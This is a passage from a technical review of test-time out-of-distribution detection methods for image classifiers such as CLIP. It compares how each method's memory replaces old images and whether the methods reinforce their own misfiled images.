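Fast replacement is a weakness when outliers stop arriving. If 1% of ID images score low enough to enter the outlier queue, 30,000 ID images will push out every real outlier. When the same type of outlier returns, TANL has to learn it again.

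OODD's priority queue instead keeps the images that look least like the ID classes, however old they are. Yang and colleagues tested it with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier, not CLIP. Three outlier sets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers), arrived one after another, and the order varied so that each set came first, second and third once. The table rearranges their FPR95 results, in percent, by position.

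| Outlier set | Without OODD | OODD, set arrives first | OODD, set arrives second | OODD, set arrives third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 53.56 | 35.33 | 42.40 | 45.42 |
| Places | 60.70 | 50.60 | 53.61 | 58.63 |
| SVHN | 51.75 | 8.12 | 17.76 | 18.68 |

OODD helps every set in every position, but the gain always shrinks the later a set arrives. For Places it falls from 10 points to 2. Yang and colleagues cite the larger gains for earlier sets as a sign that the method works. We would also expect this pattern from a queue that is slow to replace old images. The queue holds 512 images in this test, and if very unfamiliar outliers have filled it, many later outliers never enter.

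TINS, which stores learned text vectors instead of images, provides a more direct test of the same problem. Once its bank of 2,000 vectors is full, it follows a similar rule and keeps the vectors least similar to the ID classes. To keep the bank from becoming outdated, TINS collects the rejected vectors in a buffer. When the buffer also reaches 2,000, TINS merges the better half of it with the bank and draws 2,000 vectors at random from the resulting 3,000. Each vector in the bank has a two-in-three chance of surviving a refresh, so only about 30% would survive three.

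Yang and colleagues ran TINS with and without the buffer on the same four sequences as TANL. The table compares average FPR95, in percent, on the four ImageNet outlier sets.

| Method | How old entries leave | Reset before each set | Changing outliers, no reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANL | Oldest first | 9.81 | 9.99 to 10.68 |
| Online prototypes | Nothing leaves, but update steps shrink | 12.79 | 12.60 to 13.50 |
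| TINS without the buffer | Most similar to the ID classes first | 6.68 | 13.23 to 14.92 |
| TINS with the buffer | As above, plus random refreshes | 6.72 | 7.54 to 10.40 |

The buffer makes no difference when the memory is reset before each outlier set. When the outliers change without a reset, TINS without the buffer accepts about twice as many of them, and the buffer removes roughly 60% of that increase. The standard benchmark does not show this weakness because it resets the memory before every set. TINS has the lowest FPR95 in the table after a reset, but without the buffer it is worse than both other methods once the outliers change.

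The online prototypes do well without discarding anything, which seems to contradict the idea that a memory must discard old data. This may be because the method has 10,000 outlier prototypes and an image mainly moves the ones whose labels it resembles. A run of plant images therefore probably leaves the fabric prototypes close to where they started.

When Wu and colleagues changed the outliers, they found that DCAC also benefits from separate caches and from dropping the oldest image first. They attribute the advantage of separate caches to a switch from landscapes to plants, but the landscapes, from Places, come last in their test. The general argument still holds, since a shared cache full of textures would be just as useless for plants.

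AdaNeg has a row for each word, like the online prototypes, and keeps extreme images permanently, like the priority queues. A new type of outlier can fill empty rows without displacing anything, so AdaNeg's old images should interfere less than OODD's do. They would still interfere when two types share a row. If ten very low-scoring landscapes fill the "valley" row, later outliers that match "valley" can't enter unless they score even lower. Zhang and Zhang started with an empty memory for each outlier set, so their results don't show how often this happens.

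As Tang and colleagues describe it, CoEvo never removes words from its list of negative words. Words that suited one type of outlier stay on the list after the outliers change, and they can then only lower the scores of ID images that resemble them.

TTL keeps a bank of 2,048 learned text vectors and favours those farthest from any ID class name. On ImageNet, each update produces 1,000 candidates, one per class, so the bank fills after three updates, or 192 images. By then the prompts have barely changed from the ordinary class prompts they started as, so these early vectors are close to the class names and are the first to be replaced when vectors farther away arrive. The rule therefore removes poor early vectors, though it can keep outdated ones later.

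### The start of the stream

A single FPR95 for a long stream barely reflects a poor start. If AdaNeg did no better than NegLabel on the first 1,000 of 90,000 images, its FPR95 on SUN would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points. Zhang and Zhang therefore tested the same mixture, five ID images to every four SUN outliers, at five stream lengths. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| Images in the stream | NegLabel | AdaNeg |
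|---|---|---|
| 90 | 14.00 | 6.00 |
| 900 | 20.44 | 10.12 |
| 9,000 | 20.71 | 9.78 |
| 45,000 | 20.51 | 9.66 |
| 90,000 | 20.53 | 9.50 |

AdaNeg accepts fewer than half as many outliers as NegLabel at every stream length. The eight-point gap at 90 images is only about three outliers. From 900 images upwards, the gain grows by less than a point.

TANL's FPR95 levels off only at about 10,000 images, although its queues hold just 300 images each. This may be partly because early images make up a smaller share of a longer stream. If the first 500 images get poor scores, they are half of a stream of 1,000 images but only 5% of a stream of 10,000. FPR95 would then keep falling as the stream gets longer, even if TANL stopped improving after the first 500 images.

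The first ten batches, about 5,000 images at a batch size of 512, show the start of the stream more directly. DCAC and OODD both gave unstable AUROCs there. Some of OODD's instability is probably noise. In its stream of 10,000 ID images and 100 outliers, each batch would contain only about five outliers, so the per-batch AUROC would fluctuate even if the detector never changed. Yang and colleagues' comparison of different starting images is still informative, because the same noise affects every version.

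### Batch size

The benchmark streams arrive in batches, and batch size affects the scores of some methods. TANL chooses its words based partly on the images in a batch before scoring any of them, so an image can benefit from others that a one-at-a-time system would not have received yet. Zhang and colleagues found that larger batches lowered TANL's FPR95 on near-OOD sets. With a batch size of 1, TANL still did better than NegLabel.

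Larger batches also take longer to collect. A camera that takes one picture per second needs more than four minutes to collect 256 images, which may be too slow for an alarm. The published TANL results use batches of 256, so a user who needs an answer as each image arrives should expect somewhat worse detection than the main tables report.

A larger batch can also make detection worse for TTL, because the method trains its prompts once per batch. Each update then uses more images, but there are fewer updates. A stream of 90,000 images allows about 1,400 updates with a batch size of 64 and only 176 with a batch size of 512. The paper uses 64 as a compromise. It also reports that the presumed outliers separate increasingly clearly into real outliers and misplaced ID images over the first 200 batches, or 12,800 images. A short stream may therefore end before TTL has learned to tell the two apart.

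## Whether the methods reinforce their own mistakes

A method that learns from its own decisions can reinforce its mistakes. If it stores a photograph of a husky, an ID image, as an outlier, that photograph lowers the scores of other huskies. The method then stores any husky that scores below the outlier cut-off, which lowers husky scores further.

A method can reinforce its own mistakes only if the images it stores change the scores of later images and those changed scores decide what it stores next. Every memory in these methods changes later scores, but only methods with adapted-score admission use the changed scores to decide what to store.

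Let *r* be the average number of further misfiled images that one misfiled image causes before it leaves the memory. If *r* is below 1, then *n* original mistakes grow to

$$n+nr+nr^2+\dots=\frac{n}{1-r}$$

At *r* = 0.5 there are twice as many mistakes, and at *r* = 0.9 there are ten times as many. At 1 or above, mistakes accumulate until they fill the memory.

In AdaNeg, OODD and DCAC, which use fixed-score admission, *r* is zero. Mistakes can still accumulate, as they do in AdaNeg's memory when ID images vastly outnumber outliers, but each one comes from the original score. Once an AdaNeg row or OODD queue is full, a new image is stored only if its score is more extreme than that of an image already there. A misfiled image can therefore keep others out, but it cannot cause others to be admitted. AdaGap is a partial exception, because the images already seen shift its cut-offs.

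TANL and CoEvo admit images by scores that their memories have changed, so *r* can be above zero. Neither paper measures it.

### One misfiled photograph in AdaNeg and in TANL

Take a photograph of huskies pulling a sled through a snowstorm, with the dogs small and half hidden. Suppose NegLabel scores it 0.20. That is below AdaNeg's cut-off of 0.25, so AdaNeg stores it as an outlier in the row for "blizzard". (The scores and cosines in this example are invented.)

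A second husky photograph has a NegLabel score of 0.60, which falls in the gap, so AdaNeg does not store it. Its cosine is 0.80 with the misfiled photograph and 0.75 with the only picture in the "husky" row. Its sample-adaptive score is therefore about 0.01, but would have been close to 1 without the mistake. This lowers its final score from 0.70 to 0.60. No misfiled image can change a final score by more than 0.1, because that is the most the stored images can contribute.

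The damage also shrinks as the "husky" row fills. Suppose the row holds ten photographs, each with a cosine of 0.75 to the new image and 0.70 to each of the others. Their weighted average has a cosine of 0.88 with the new image, because averaging reduces the differences between individual photographs. This is higher than the misfiled photograph's 0.80, so the sample-adaptive score returns to nearly 1. The second husky's admission score stays at 0.60 throughout, so AdaNeg never stores it as an outlier.

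The same photograph changes TANL's word list. "Iditarod", the sled-dog race, came last in Zhang and colleagues' ranking for Textures, with an activation difference of −0.00072. Suppose 30% of the misfiled photograph's softmax falls on that word. As one of 300 images in the outlier queue, the photograph adds 0.30/300 = 0.001 to the word's activation on presumed outliers. The difference rises to about +0.0003, which is 20 times an equal share of the softmax and probably enough to enter the top 1,000. Three such photographs would raise it to +0.0023, above the 0.0022 of the top-ranked word, "grating".

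Suppose the next image is a clear photograph of another sled team. Its term for "iditarod" is 1.5 times the sum of its terms for the class names, and all the other negative words together add at most a quarter of that sum. Without "iditarod" on the list, the photograph scores at least 0.80 and TANL stores it as ID. With "iditarod" in first place, every one of the growing lists includes the word, and the score falls below 0.40. At a threshold of 0.5, TANL then stores the photograph as an outlier, which raises the word's activation again. The photograph also stays out of the ID queue, where it would have lowered that activation.

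The loop continues only if another image of a sled team arrives before the earlier ones leave the queue. If TANL adds 100 images to the outlier queue from each batch of 256, an image stays for three more batches, or 768 images. In a shuffled stream of 50,000 ImageNet images and 49,000 outliers, a class with 50 images supplies, on average, about 0.4 of those 768. Related classes add a few more, but a mistake about one class is unlikely to spread, so the standard benchmark is a mild test of feedback.

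This changes when outliers are rare. If they make up 1% of the stream and the outlier queue receives only three images per batch, an image stays in the queue for 100 batches, during which about 25 more images from the same class arrive. An hour of video of one dog-sled race would supply many more.

When CoEvo misfiles a photograph of a sled team as an outlier, it can make the same error more likely in two ways. The photograph enters the image memory, which can lower another image's admission score by at most 0.2. CoEvo also adds the five nearest words to the negative list, which affects the text score, and that score makes up 80% of the admission score. Suppose a second sled team has a text score of 0.75 and an image score of 1, for an admission score of 0.80. If the image score falls to zero, the admission score is still 0.60. If "iditarod" also joins the list, with the same strength as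 in the TANL example, the text score falls to 0.35 and the admission score to 0.28, so CoEvo files the second photograph as an outlier too. Images can be removed from CoEvo's memory, but Tang and colleagues describe no way to remove a word from the list.

### What the loop adds when most decisions are right

Feedback also helps when the stored images are mostly sorted correctly, because better words sort images more accurately, which in turn leads to better words. When Zhang and colleagues kept TANL's first admission score throughout, near-OOD FPR95 rose from 60.06% to 63.00%.

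The loop accounts for 2.9 points of TANL's 9.4-point improvement over NegLabel on near-OOD sets, and 1.8 of 6.5 points on far-OOD sets. Its true contribution is probably smaller, because the frozen score came from a crude word list.

CoEvo's results suggest that admitting images by an adapted score does little for an image memory on its own. When CoEvo updates only its images, its admission score depends on what it has stored, yet it does only about as well as AdaNeg, which admits images by a fixed score. The two methods also weight their stored images differently, so the comparison is rough. Tang and colleagues did not test CoEvo using the NegLabel score to decide which images to admit.

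The gain may also depend on how common outliers are. On CIFAR-10, AdaND's detector did slightly better when it learned from its own decisions instead of CLIP's if outliers were common, but much worse if they were not. AdaND trains a layer and TANL does not, but both comparisons switch from labels that the method cannot alter to labels that it can. Zhang and colleagues ran the frozen-admission test only on their standard benchmark, so it does not show whether TANL's loop would still help in a stream with few outliers.

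### Misfiling the first batch on purpose

TANL is most vulnerable to its own mistakes at the start, when its words come from noise and class names. Zhang and colleagues tested this by putting a chosen share of the images stored from the first batch of 256 into the wrong queue, then running TANL normally on ImageNet mixed with SSB-hard, the harder near-OOD set. FPR95 rose with the share of misplaced images, but TANL outperformed NegLabel until more than about 80% were misplaced. They conclude that TANL's initial classifier needs to be only about 20% accurate.

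When more than half of the images in each group are misclassified, the batch favours words that match ID images over words that match outliers. TANL recovered from such starts and still finished ahead of NegLabel.

But the conclusion about a 20% accurate classifier is too strong. A classifier that poor would missort images in every batch, whereas in the test the sorting returned to normal after the first. The first batch also cannot fill the queues. If it adds 100 images to each, the other 200 places still hold their initial contents, so with 80% of the new images wrong, 27% of each queue is wrong.

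The test also gives some evidence that TANL's mistakes outlast the images that caused them. At 100 images per batch, the misfiled images are gone after three more batches, about 1% of a 99,000-image stream. If Zhang and colleagues used the whole stream, bad scores during that 1% could explain only part of TANL's lost lead, which averages more than nine points on near-OOD sets. The rest would have to come from later images that TANL sorted wrongly because of the first ones, or from the automatic threshold, which recovers slowly because it uses the last 20,000 scores.

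Several conditions remain untested, including a steady error rate, which would keep part of each queue wrong for the whole stream. The closest evidence comes from the sorted streams, where TANL lost almost half its gain over NegLabel. If the errors are spread evenly over the classes, TANL can probably tolerate many of them, because they shrink the differences between words without changing the words' ranking much.

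Errors concentrated in one class are more dangerous than errors spread across many. The corruption test probably chose its misfiled images without regard to class, so 80 misfiled ID images would come from nearly 80 different classes and no single word would gain much. If all 80 showed sled teams, "iditarod" would rank far ahead of every useful word.

The test also had nearly equal numbers of ID images and outliers, so real outliers soon replaced the misfiled images. This would take much longer if outliers were rare. The test covered only a memory that discards its oldest images. An equally bad first batch would permanently leave words on CoEvo's list, and no one has tested how much harm they would do.

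None of the papers on AdaNeg, OODD, DCAC, TANL and CoEvo reports a test in which someone deliberately adds misleading images to the stream. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that CoEvo's rule for updating its memory may work poorly in "highly noisy or adversarial" conditions, and they suggest an update rule that takes uncertainty into account. Admitting images to memory by a fixed score would limit such an attack, because planted images could not make the method store images that its rule would otherwise reject. The planted images could still distort later scores and, in AdaNeg and OODD, keep real outliers out of a full memory.

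### How well the safeguards work

All the methods that sort images into ID and outlier memories leave a gap between the two cut-offs to avoid storing doubtful images. In CoEvo, detection improved as the gap widened from zero, then levelled off. In TANL, a small gap lowered FPR95 on the far-OOD sets, but a narrower one worked better on the near-OOD sets, as it did in AdaNeg.

These tests show that a gap improves detection on average, but none measures how many misfiled images it prevents. A gap also gives less protection when images are admitted by their adapted scores. In the TANL example, "iditarod" moved a photograph's score from at least 0.80 to below 0.40, across the gap from 0.40 to 0.60.

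When a row is full, entropy rules replace uncertain images with more certain ones. CoEvo uses such a rule to keep its stored images from drifting, but Tang and colleagues do not test CoEvo without it. The rule cannot remove a confident mistake. CoEvo also computes entropy from an image's similarity to the current proxies, which include any misfiled images, so a new image can look certain because it closely resembles a misfiled one.

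TANL and Wu and colleagues' DCAC discard images by age, which limits how long any mistake can last. Short memories also do well in the experiments. TANL gained nothing from queues longer than 300 images. CoEvo's detection improved with longer rows up to a moderate length and then became slightly worse, which Tang and colleagues attribute to stale or less relevant images. OODD has no age limit, and Yang and colleagues found that a very long queue weakened its detection because ID images accumulated in it. OODD's admission score is fixed, so misfiled images can do this kind of harm without any feedback.

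CoEvo also keeps the text vectors of the ID class names fixed while its negative words change, so mistaken images cannot alter the description of a class. This protects the text score, which makes up 80% of the admission score, from one kind of drift, but new negative words can still lower the score, as in the sled-team example. The class name matters much less in the final score, which gives images 80% of the weight. Each ID row includes the class name's vector, but if the row also contains a single photograph with a cosine of 0.75 to the test image, the name gets only about 6% of the weight. Tang and colleagues do not compare fixed with changing ID words, so they do not measure how much this safeguard helps.

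The evidence for a starting stock is strongest in the early batches. OODD's results fluctuated more when its queue started empty, but after several batches the starting method made little difference. TANL's frozen-admission test supports a starting stock indirectly. Words chosen from noise images and class names sorted the stream well enough for TANL to beat NegLabel clearly, so a poor start is avoidable, at least on everyday photographs. Neither test shows that a starting stock prevents feedback after the stock has left the memory.

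### Drift when CLIP classifies images

Researchers understand this kind of feedback better in classification, where the aim is to choose the right class for images that look different from the training data. Failures there are a reason for caution, but they do not show how often an outlier detector would fail.

*CLIPTTA* (Lafon, Vargas Hakim and colleagues, 2025) describes two failures of methods such as Tent, which adapt a network by making its predictions more confident. In pseudo-label drift, the network strengthens its own predictions whether or not they are right. This can lead to class collapse, where the network assigns almost every image to a few classes.

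CLIPTTA, their alternative, also updates the network, but its loss compares each image with the predicted class names of the other images in the batch. An image with the wrong prediction can then move towards the correct class if a similar image in the batch has the right one. The loss also weakens the update when one class dominates the batch. With two classes, *a* and *b*, the update contains the factor

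$$\frac{N_aN_b}{N_aq_a+N_bq_b}$$

where *N* is the number of images in the batch assigned to each class and *q* is the current image's probability for that class. For an image with *q*_a = 0.6 in a batch of 100, the factor is 50 when the classes are equally common. It falls to 8 when 95 images belong to *a*, and to 1.7 when 99 do. The update thus slows down before the predictions collapse completely. TANL has no such brake: an image in its queue has the same influence whether the queue is mixed or nearly all from one class. AdaGap comes closest among the detectors, since it makes admission stricter for whichever kind of image is rarer.

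Lafon and colleagues also add a loss for streams that contain unknown classes. It uses MCM's score to give each image a weight for being ID, then increases the squared difference between the average scores of the presumed ID images and the presumed outliers. This separates the two groups, but it also tends to lower the score of an ID image that already scores low. Lafon and colleagues report better classification and outlier detection with this loss, but their network changes during testing, so the results do not carry over directly to methods that leave CLIP unchanged.

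Adaptation can also make a prediction worse without any feedback from earlier images. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?*, compared predictions before and after TPT, which adjusts the text prompt for one image at a time. On ImageNet and on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, more than 90% of adaptations either left the outcome unchanged or turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The second group is the main concern, but the combined figure does not show how large it is. Because TPT resets the prompt after each image, none of these errors could affect the next one.

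They then tried to predict which images would benefit from adaptation by checking whether CLIP gives similar predictions for altered copies of the same picture. When the copies agree, their method skips the adaptation. On ImageNet, it could skip 85% of adaptations while keeping or slightly improving accuracy. Across ImageNet and four variants, agreement between copies separated helpful adaptations from the rest with an AUROC of 89%, compared with 61% for MCM's confidence score, where 50% is chance. This suggests testing whether agreement between copies would also select images for the memory in outlier detection better than a gap in the OOD score, a test the papers don't report.

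Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 adaptation methods for classification under the same conditions in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*. When they carried prompt updates from one image to the next, accuracy collapsed unless they added a control such as periodically resetting the prompt. Periodically emptying an outlier detector's memory would similarly limit how long its mistakes last, but it would also discard the correct examples the detector had collected.

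Their results also show that a method can fail severely even if it leaves the network unchanged. BCA, which updates estimates of the classes instead of the network, classified 3.93% of corrupted ImageNet images correctly, against 25.51% for CLIP without adaptation. BCA's errors may have reinforced themselves through these updates. But R-TPT, which like TPT treats each image separately and so carries no errors from one image to the next, scored only 4.54% on the same images, so low accuracy alone does not prove that errors accumulated. TDA, whose memory of test images is the closest to AdaNeg's, scored 27.86%, slightly better than unadapted CLIP.
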